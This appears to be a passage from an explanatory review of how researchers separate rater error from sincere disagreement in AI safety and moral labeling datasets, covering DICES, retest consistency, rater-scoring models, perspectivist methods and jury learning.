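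The removals were uneven across groups. Published breakdowns from before and after filtering show that the filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. It removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters (those of Latin American or Hispanic background). The men who were removed may have been less careful. But if some of them answered sincerely, the filter changed the balance of opinion as well as the quality of the data, before anyone compared the groups.

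Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere beliefs from noise such as rater error, poor task design and low-quality items, and they call for more work on the distinction. DICES is therefore much better at measuring how much raters disagree than how much of that disagreement is legitimate pluralism.

### Agreement within groups

In DICES-350, which group of raters agreed most with one another depends on the measure. White raters were the most likely to choose the same answer as the rest of their group, but Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance.

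The adjustment matters because a group that nearly always answers "safe" will often agree even if its members ignore the conversations. Two people who each pick "safe" at random 90% of the time will match on 82% of conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For these two people, alpha would be about zero.

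In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used alpha to test whether demographic groups in DICES-350 share a distinct view. They divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To check whether a result could be chance, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times, left the ratings unchanged, and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a result as extreme.

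Neither age nor gender produced a significant result alone. Combining gender with race or ethnicity did:

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White men had the highest ratio. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to white men's strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so treating them as sharing one view of safety would misrepresent most of them. Even the highest agreement in the table is far below 1.

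These comparisons involve many tests on few people. The panel had only nine White men and nine Asian women. Two of the DICES-350 results based on these measures remained significant after correction for the number of tests: the ratio for White men and Latine women's agreement with other raters. The others are better read as leads for new studies than as established differences. Prabhakaran and colleagues also say more work is needed to separate disagreement worth keeping from undesirable disagreement, such as that caused by poor training.

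### Strictness and its exceptions

A group can be stricter than others without its members agreeing with each other more. Homan and colleagues studied strictness by combining both DICES sets, which together have 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model gave each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, so that one very strict person or one very offensive reply would not distort the comparison between groups.

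Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe than older ones. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the paper's estimates, chart and discussion all show this pattern. The average age difference did not hold for every conversation, since 67% of the oldest group called the lynching conversation unsafe and only 55% of the youngest did.

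Some of the most striking estimates concern Indigenous raters, of whom the study had only ten. Their estimated chance of giving an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, the two figures differed by only 11 percentage points. Lower education was also estimated to raise the odds of an "unsafe" rating about threefold more for Indigenous raters than for White raters. The 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly smaller effect to a much larger one. Hundreds of judgments from each rater give a good picture of that person, but they don't make a group of ten representative of a population.

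Differences between groups also depend on the question. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a successor to DICES for AI-generated images, which contains 31,980 responses to 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Its raters came from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and raters from at least 20 of these rated each pair. Overall reliability was still only 0.24. Raters generally considered the images less harmful to themselves than to others.

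In *Just a strange pic* (2025), another analysis of image-safety ratings, demographic gaps were smaller when raters were asked about harm to others than when they were asked about harm to themselves. For harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average score of 1.09 and White raters gave 0.70. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, which cut the gap by about half. The gap between women and men shrank even more, from 0.21 to 0.08.

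### How much demographics explain

In Homan and colleagues' models of the full data, the measured characteristics, which included the phase of data collection, accounted for 28% to 30% of the variation in ratings. That share isn't purely demographic, because the last phase deliberately contained more unsafe conversations. A model given only which rater had judged which conversation explained 59% of the variation, and adding demographics and phase raised this only to 60%.

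Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, isolated demographics more directly. In its simplest form, their model writes rater *i*'s rating of item *j* as

*H*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *β*₀ is the overall average, *u*ᵢ is how strict the rater generally is, *v*ⱼ is how unsafe the item generally seems, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. For yes-or-no ratings, they used a version that predicts probabilities. They then added age, gender and ethnicity to see how much of the variation in *u*ᵢ these could account for. In DICES-990, it was 7.41%. The average across eight safety datasets was 5.25%.

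About 93% of the variation in strictness among DICES-990 raters therefore remained after taking their demographics into account. The 7.41% that demographics explain is a share of the variation in general strictness, not of all disagreement. If one group objects more to racist jokes and another objects equally more to sexual ones, their average strictness may be the same. The difference between them would then be included in *ε*ᵢⱼ and not in the 7.41%.

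Geography had a similar effect. Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Cultural zone alone accounted for 7.61% of the variation in strictness in DICES-990, and it accounted for a further 6.53% when added to a model that already included demographics. The effects of culture and demographics therefore seem at least partly separate, although DICES-990 has raters in only two countries, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about culture.

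Small average effects can still change many labels. Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four broader groups by their values and looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. DICES-990 covers two of these groups, and 130 of its 990 conversations (13.1%) met the test. In 107 of them, the objecting group was the one with more traditional and survival-oriented values. All its raters shared one ethnicity, so the effects of culture and ethnicity can't be separated in this data. The test counted any split that was more likely than not. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the rate across the datasets from roughly 10% to about 3%.

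A rater's earlier ratings predict their other ratings much better than demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in DICES-990 and several other datasets, and tested it on raters it hadn't seen in training. On DICES, the model's predictions improved significantly when it was given some of a rater's earlier ratings, but little, if at all, when it was given the rater's demographics. Another language model then summarized the earlier ratings as a short description of the rater's values, which preserved more than 70% of the useful information.

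When Sorensen and colleagues assigned each DICES rater to whichever of two such descriptions fitted best, they kept 60% of the useful information about raters. With eight descriptions, predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each rater. Much of the predictable disagreement in DICES therefore seems to follow a few recurring patterns, which independent mistakes by raters would not produce.

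However, a recurring pattern in a person's ratings doesn't necessarily reflect a moral conviction. The language model inferred the raters' values from their ratings, and nobody asked the raters whether they held those values. A person who objects to every mention of politics may care deeply about neutrality, or may have misunderstood the question about political affiliation in the same way each time. Either way, the answers would be consistent, and the model could produce the same description.

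## How can a rater's mistake be told from a sincere disagreement?

Suppose three people judge whether an online post is hateful, and they split two to one. The votes alone can't show whether the dissenter made a mistake or sincerely disagrees, because either can produce the same split.

Suppose the post has a correct label and each rater finds it 90% of the time. The chance that exactly one of the three gets it wrong is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 2.7%. The panel therefore splits 27% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 90% of people sincerely hold one view of the post and 10% hold the other. By the same arithmetic, three people drawn at random also split 27% of the time.

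A larger panel wouldn't show whether the minority votes are mistakes or sincere disagreement. Each vote has a 90% chance of going one way under either explanation, so any set of single votes on the post is equally likely under both. A hundred raters would only give a good estimate of the 90–10 split.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Its definition assumes that raters usually give their best judgment, but single votes can't confirm this. Mistakes and sincere disagreement can also occur together. Chew and colleagues point out that a rater with an unusual but defensible reading of a task can still apply it inconsistently.

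### Asking the same people again

We can tell the two imaginary populations apart by asking the question again. Suppose 1,000 people judge the post, 100 of them dissent, and all 1,000 judge it again after forgetting their answers. If the dissent came from independent mistakes, like Emil's in the loan case, about 90 of the dissenters will switch to the majority's answer. If it was sincere, like Dora's, all 100 will give the same answer again.

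The result of a consistency check depends on which raters researchers look at. Even in the careless population, 82% of all raters would give the same answer twice, because most of them would be right both times, but only 10% of the dissenters would repeat their answer.

Raters often change their own answers. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 short texts and then label them again two weeks later. The tasks ranged from spotting offensive language to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier raters disagreed, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

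Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same rate, 74.5%, for hate speech, which is closer to moral judgment. They analysed only the 22 people who had passed every attention check. Half of the posts appeared in a different language the second time, but this didn't make answers less consistent. Individual raters' rates ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so the rater at 20% may have confused the two options in one of the rounds.

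*Consistency is Key* proposes checking both whether raters agree with one another and whether each rater gives the same answer when asked again. If raters disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. Only 14.5% of the texts fell into the category for differing perspectives, while 36.5% fell into the ambiguous category. The scheme is plausible, but an experiment failed to validate it. Two researchers sorted texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and their sorting was not significantly related to the agreement figures. They also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

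Rescoring can also bring raters closer together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective various texts were and later rescored 250 of them. Their scores changed most on the texts where they had originally differed most. The two raters' second scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than the correlation between either rater's own first and second scores. Chance explains some of this, because the 250 texts included some with very large initial differences, and extreme results tend to be followed by milder ones. Even so, much of the original disagreement doesn't seem to have been a stable difference of opinion.

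Researchers can also let raters choose several labels at once, which needs no second session. Raters in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) had this option when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, but 83% of their responses contained a single label. Most of the variation was therefore between people rather than within individuals who felt torn. However, a rater who feels sure of an answer may still give a different one two weeks later.

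Few projects check whether raters give the same answer when asked again. *Consistency is Key* searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. In most of the papers that gave enough detail, raters answered the repeated question in the same session, so they may simply have remembered their first answer.

### Models that score the raters

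Without repeated ratings, researchers often estimate a rater's reliability by comparing that person's answers with everyone else's across many items. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's choices. It then calculates how often each rater disagrees with those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the raters who disagree least, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

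In a simple version with two equally common labels and equally likely errors in both directions, a rater with accuracy *a* gets the weight ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). A rater who is 90% accurate gets 2.20 and one who is 60% accurate gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters who all choose the other label. This is useful for labeling photographs of cats, because the five are probably guessing.

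MACE, the filter that screened workers for Scruples' action pairs, works similarly. It treats every answer as either the item's true label or "spam", which is whatever label the rater tends to give otherwise. A rater's "competence" is the estimated probability that they are not spamming.

Both methods assume one true label per item, so they treat sincere dissent like Dora's as error. Suppose she judges twenty stories, disagreeing with the rest of the panel on all ten that concern duties to family and agreeing on the other ten. A simple count of matches puts her at 50%, the same as a rater who tosses a coin. MACE also uses which labels she chose, so it may score the two differently, but it can treat her ten dissents only as lapses. Asking both raters to judge the stories again would distinguish them, because Dora would repeat all twenty answers and the coin tosser only about ten.

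In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters whose true opinions they knew. About 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. The groups held opposite views on some of the 500 items, and all raters sometimes answered at random. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE still recovered the majority's views but lost more of the minority's. MACE's competence scores correlated at only 0.58 with the raters' true competence, so anyone relying on these scores could mistake good raters who disagreed for bad ones.

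Ivey and colleagues' own model, also called NUTMEG, allows each group its own true label for every item. Its competence scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. However, it requires each rater's group as input and assumes that all members of a group share one view. Demographics explained so little of DICES raters' strictness that many sincere dissenters would disagree with their own age or ethnic group, and NUTMEG would treat their answers as spam too.

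Small groups also make the distinction harder to draw. If a minority makes up 10% of raters and each item is rated by five randomly chosen raters, about 59% of items will have no minority rater. On real ratings, NUTMEG improved predictions of which messages people would find polite, but it made no significant difference for offensiveness.

### Correcting for inconsistency

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used repeated ratings to estimate how much of the disagreement between raters is stable. They define a rater's *primary label* as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. Any other answer is a flip. The method estimates how common flips are, corrects the disagreement for them, and compares a classifier's decisions with individual raters' primary labels.

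If a rater flips with probability *f*, two answers to a yes-or-no question differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore

*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated ratings. Few raters had judged the same comment often enough for an individual estimate, so the researchers pooled comments with similar splits between toxic and non-toxic ratings. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, a rater's repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so *f* was about 0.18.

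Random flips pull any split towards 50–50, and the correction reverses this. If *s* is the observed share of "toxic" votes, the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

*q* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*).

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, *q* is about 0.65. The same formula distinguishes careless raters from sincere ones in the example of the hateful post. The careless raters would contradict themselves 18% of the time, so *f* is 0.1 and *q* is (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1, which removes the dissent. The sincere raters would never contradict themselves, so *f* is 0 and *q* remains 0.9.

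To score a classifier, Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and compared the classifier's single prediction with each label. They reported ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best published model for Jigsaw scored 0.95 when the majority label was treated as the truth. Against individuals' primary labels, even an oracle that always gave the majority label scored only 0.73. They also tested one real model both ways, and its score fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against primary labels.

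The oracle scored 0.697 against the uncorrected votes, and correcting for flips changed this only slightly. On this estimate, most of the disagreement about toxicity is stable. But the estimate is uncertain, since calculating *f* from patterns across raters, rather than from repeated ratings, gave the oracle a score of 0.806.

Gordon and colleagues checked the method on cases where one person had judged the same comment at least three times, using that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction brought measured accuracy 27.4% closer to its value under those labels, so it removed part of the noise. Because the method works on the split of votes as a whole, it can estimate that some of the four dissenting votes on a comment are slips, but it can't identify which ones.

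### Giving an opinion and applying a rule

Whether a dissenting vote is a mistake also depends on what the rater was asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *descriptive* instructions, which ask for the rater's own view, from *prescriptive* instructions, which ask the rater to apply a given rule. Under descriptive instructions, "yes" is a valid answer to "Was the man wrong to refuse his sister the loan?" If the instructions said that nobody owes a relative a second loan while the first is unpaid, and the sister had not repaid her first, the same "yes" would be an error, whatever the rater believes.

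Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

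People were assigned to groups at random, so those in the descriptive group are unlikely to have been much more careless than those given detailed guidelines. Their low agreement therefore probably came mostly from different ideas of what is hateful, although detailed guidelines may also have made people read more attentively. People given a short definition relied on their own views and disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group.

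Raters can apply a rule they reject, so high agreement under prescriptive instructions, such as the kappa of 0.78, is weak evidence that they share values or that the guidelines changed anyone's mind. When raters split under those instructions, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear, and the project can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Under descriptive instructions, the split may be what the researchers wanted to record.

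*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that prescriptive projects record which guideline each rater relied on for each item, which would help explain why raters disagree. If two raters who disagree cite different guidelines, the guidelines may conflict. If they cite the same one, either a rater misapplied it or its wording allows both readings. Many projects' instructions are neither clearly descriptive nor clearly prescriptive, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels neither survey people's beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

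### Preferences that form during the task

Some answers are neither mistakes nor settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preference until someone asks for one. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. Later experiments found that people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" than when they hear "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

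Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever seems important at that moment. It carries some information about the person's values, but they may answer differently if the question is reworded or asked on another day.

The evidence comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings on scales up to 100. In PRISM, one person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side each time. In PluriHarms, one person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests that asked, in different words, for the same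 way to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

When people in PluriHarms rated prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the pairs of ratings differed by no more than 15 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeated ratings in PRISM and called 57% of them non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages describe inconsistent answers, not raters' answers in general.

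We also can't tell from a changed answer whether the rater has a weak preference or made a mistake. Someone with a weak preference who chooses answer A three times out of four will repeat their previous choice 62.5% of the time, and so will someone who firmly prefers A but clicks the wrong button a quarter of the time. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which gives a classifier no credit for matching a rater's less frequent answer even if that rater would have accepted it.

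Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test whether answers are stable before deciding how to combine them. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. A rater who gives 100 to nearly every prompt will look very consistent, while one who weighs each case will vary more. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove more permissive raters along with the noise, much as DICES's quality filter may have removed some sincere raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

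### What highlighted words can show

In HateXplain, a collection of online posts with three raters each, no rater labeled the same post twice, but raters highlighted the words that led them to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses these highlights to look for careless reading. Raters chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", and disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

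A rater who misread such a post might highlight different words from the others. The study measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above one half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was about the same whether a pair agreed on the label (0.568) or not (0.586). This suggests that many raters saw the same evidence but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places.

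Raters who highlight the same words may still disagree by mistake. One may have misunderstood the definition of hate speech, or noticed a slur without realizing that the writer was quoting it. The study acknowledges that three raters per post are not enough to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

Labels from three raters are also a poor test of a classifier. The study's standard model, trained on majority labels, matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of divided ones. Training on soft labels made no significant difference. A version with a separate output for each frequent rater matched the majority on only 55% of divided posts, although it was less confident when it was wrong. The study presents this as evidence that better training can't fix the labels.

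But even a predictor that knew the population's opinion would miss some of these labels, as the oracle in Scruples does. If people were split 60–40 over a post, it would match the majority vote in only 60% of the three-person panels that disagreed. A score of 58% may therefore be due more to the small panels than to the model.

### Mistakes that people repeat

A rater who is wrong about the facts can make the same mistake every time. Suppose another rater, Farah, thinks the man was wrong to refuse the loan because she believes the law obliges people to pay a sibling's rent. She will vote "wrong" today and again in two weeks, so a retest won't distinguish her from Dora. To tell them apart, researchers would have to correct the legal mistake and ask again. Farah might then change her vote, but the correction would give Dora no reason to change hers, since her view never depended on the law.

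Raters may also disagree because they interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give stable ratings that reflect a real preference, yet their disagreement may disappear if the instructions specify which meaning to use. Repeating the question can't detect this problem, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria or checking statistically whether a question works differently for different groups.

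Asking raters for their reasons could reveal both Farah's false belief and a different reading of "helpful". Ivey and colleagues describe an earlier method that removes errors by collecting and evaluating raters' explanations, though it was designed for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Moral explanations are harder to check. If Farah had written only that "family should help family", nobody would have found her mistake about the law. People can also make up a reason on the spot, just as they can make up a preference.

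## How do perspectivist methods and jury learning work without a single correct label?

Perspectivist methods predict how people would judge an item, not which label is correct. Their predictions can describe a whole population, a group or a single rater, but someone must still turn them into a decision. In jury learning, a developer does this by choosing who sits on a simulated jury, and a program predicts how its members would vote.

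### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Perspectivism* is the position that datasets and models should keep individual raters' judgments and not reduce them to one gold label. Basile and colleagues call this the strong version, in which researchers keep every label when they train or test a model. They also accept a weak version, in which a project consults many people but may combine their judgments into one label. A meeting qualifies as weak perspectivism if all the experts can give their views before the group settles on an answer. In the loan case, a weak perspectivist would collect all five votes and record "not wrong", while a strong perspectivist would train a model on all five.

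Many projects already do something close to the weak version, but some of its methods are stricter than a simple majority vote. The "qualified majority" method, for example, requires at least 12 raters and keeps an item only if the majority is statistically significant. With 12 raters and the usual 5% threshold, a 10–2 split passes and a 9–3 split fails. Five raters can't pass even if they are unanimous, because five coin tosses all match about 6% of the time. The method produces reliable labels by throwing away divided items, so it would discard the Scruples story about the cheating friend, where the vote was 8–7. A moral dataset built this way would contain few of the cases people disagree about most.

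Strong methods change the model instead. A developer can train one model to predict both the majority label and each rater's label, train several models on different raters' labels, or train on soft labels. The boundary between weak and strong methods isn't always clear. In their discussion, Basile and colleagues describe copying an item once for each label it received as the easiest strong method, but their summary of methods lists the same technique as weak.

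They also recommend that projects let raters choose several labels or "none of these", recruit people with different cultures and expertise, record how confident raters are, and report how raters were recruited and instructed. Confidence ratings might expose some of the weak preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. They would be less useful for finding mistakes like Emil's, since he could be quite sure of his verdict despite having misread the story.

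Basile and colleagues concede three disadvantages of perspectivist methods. Hiring more raters takes time and money, especially in fields such as medicine. Standard training methods are designed for one label per item, so developers may need to create new ones. Testing a model is also harder without a single correct label to compare its output with. They also list open problems, including how to separate subjectivity from error and when this is possible at all.

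### Populations, raters and groups

A perspectivist model can give three kinds of prediction. The figures here are invented for the loan case:

| Prediction for | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The population | 60% "not wrong", 40% "wrong" | Who holds each view |
| Each rater | Dora: "wrong"; Emil: "not wrong" | How to combine the votes |
| Each group | 70% of parents: "wrong" | Differences between parents |

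Predictions for individual raters contain the most information. Adding them up gives a distribution over labels, but the distribution doesn't show who chose which label. Suppose the same five people split 60–40 on the loan and again on a story about caring for an elderly parent. The two distributions are identical whether Dora dissented both times or a different pair dissented each time. A consistent pattern in one person's labels across related stories is some evidence of a stable view, and only data on individuals can show that pattern.

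A model of individual raters may also reduce the effect of mistaken votes. Emil voted "wrong", but his other votes resemble the majority's, so the model would probably predict "not wrong" for him. Researchers could treat that mismatch as a reason to ask him again. It wouldn't prove that he made a mistake, because people sometimes hold views that their other judgments don't predict.

Developers can represent each rater with a separate model output, a list of numbers the model learns for that person, or statistics about how that person usually votes. *Learning Moral Diversity* reports that models of individual raters generally match, and sometimes beat, models trained on majority labels, while better representing how much people vary.

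### How researchers score these models

A series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi, tests such models on shared datasets. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensive language. The organizers still reported how well systems predicted the majority label, but ranked them by how well they predicted the split of votes. In one conversation, two raters saw abuse and two didn't, so the organizers picked the majority label at random, and whether a system matched it depended on chance.

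In one of the datasets, three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three other people labelled tweets about Brexit and immigration. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, all three immigrants saw hate speech and the other three saw none. Random errors would not always run in the same direction, so these splits probably came from different perspectives, though with six raters we can't say how common those perspectives are. A soft label records each of these tweets as 50–50 and omits which group saw hate speech.

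The third edition therefore added a task that scores predictions for individuals. In Task A, as *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes, teams predict the distribution of labels on each item, and in Task B they predict which label each named rater chose. Fifteen teams entered. The four datasets cover irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another, so none tests moral judgment directly.

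Earlier editions scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy, the penalty that Scruples uses. Under cross-entropy, the score for a perfect prediction depends on the item. It is 0 when raters are unanimous but 0.67 when they split 60–40. The 2025 organizers replaced it with two distance measures that are always 0 for a perfect prediction.

For irony and sentence logic, they used *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If the model predicts 80–20 for a 60–40 split, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For ratings on a scale, they used *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how far the misplaced share has to move along the scale. In one sarcasm example, someone answers "hi" with "hi", and four raters score the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6. Suppose one model predicts that everyone will choose 1, and another predicts that half will choose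 1 and half 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.75 and 1.75, because 6 is further than 1 from the actual ratings of 2 and 3.

When the system predicts individual raters' answers, its score on irony and sentence logic is the share of labels it gets wrong. On the two rating scales, its score is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale.

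### How well language models predicted individual raters

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the system that won both tasks. It uses Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, which they first trained on more than 40 other datasets that include human variation. To predict a rater's label, the system puts that person's demographics and some of their past ratings into the prompt, followed by the new item. The prompt had room for about 16 past ratings for irony and about 30 for the other datasets. The model then calculates a probability for each label. Averaging these probabilities across raters gives a distribution for Task A. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the runner-up, which also predicted individual raters' labels and then combined the predictions.

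These are the scores for predicting individuals, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Raters | Winning system | Best score by any team | Always guessing the most common label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Same question | 4 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Sentence logic | 4 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

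On irony, the winning system predicted 71% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than this baseline. The winning system did better on sarcasm, where its average error was 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On the two datasets with only four raters, a smaller model from another team had the lowest error. The raters in those datasets had also written explanations, and all the leading systems used these explanations. The scores on these two datasets are less certain because each test had only 50 items.

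Newer language models may predict raters better, since larger versions of Gemma generally did better than smaller ones. But even a perfect model of people's views would still have some error, because the competition counts raters' slips as correct labels. If irony raters were as inconsistent as the people retested on hate speech, a model that predicted everyone's usual answer would still have an error of about 0.15.

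The sentence logic data could have provided a better target because its raters later reviewed the labels, as in the data that Chew and colleagues analysed. The competition used only the first round of labels, so systems earned credit for predicting labels that the raters might later have rejected.

Past ratings contributed far more to the winning system than demographics did. When Sorensen and Choi gave the system only one past rating per person, the sarcasm error rose from 0.156 to 0.185, and the error on matching questions rose from 0.119 to 0.216. Removing demographics left the sarcasm error unchanged and raised the irony error only from 0.289 to 0.295.

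### New raters and unusual raters

Every rater in that 2025 test also appeared in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested models on raters who did not. They trained Llama 3, another open language model, to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES-350. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the rater's ID number.

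When the model predicted how raters from its training data would judge new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and rater ID numbers improved them much more. Neither made a noticeable difference for new raters. An ID number can't help with a rater the model hasn't seen, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by comparing raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters who shared theirs with many others. Demographics mainly helped predict the unique raters' labels. If a dataset has only one Black graduate in his sixties, those details identify him as well as an ID number would, and the model can use them to learn how he personally rates. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse, so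 the result may depend on the data and the model.

This is a serious problem for predictions about demographic groups, but developers can also group people by how they rate. Sorensen and colleagues found that groups based on written value profiles explained more of the variation than groups based on the most predictive demographic characteristic. A developer needs some of a new person's ratings to place that person in such a group.

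Unusual raters are harder to predict even when they appear in the training data. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several classes of model on the largest collection so far of datasets with individual ratings on a scale. The models generally did better on raters who tended to agree with others. Perspectivist methods are therefore weakest for some of the people whose minority views they aim to preserve.

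Part of this weakness is unavoidable, because nobody can predict a rater who clicks at random, and such a rater will also disagree with others. A sincere dissenter is hard to predict because the model has few similar people to learn from. A high error alone doesn't show whether a rater is careless or sincere, though repeated ratings could help.

Lowmanstone and colleagues also found that models did not do significantly better on people who had supplied more ratings, but this compares different people, who may differ in other ways. Sorensen and Choi varied the number of examples for the same people and found that more examples helped. More data about a person therefore seems useful, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions for that person.

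### How jury learning predicts a juror

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses predictions for individual raters to make decisions. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each with five ratings, from a pool of 17,280 raters. Raters scored toxicity from 0 to 4 and reported characteristics such as their race, gender, politics and whether religion was important in their lives. If a score of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

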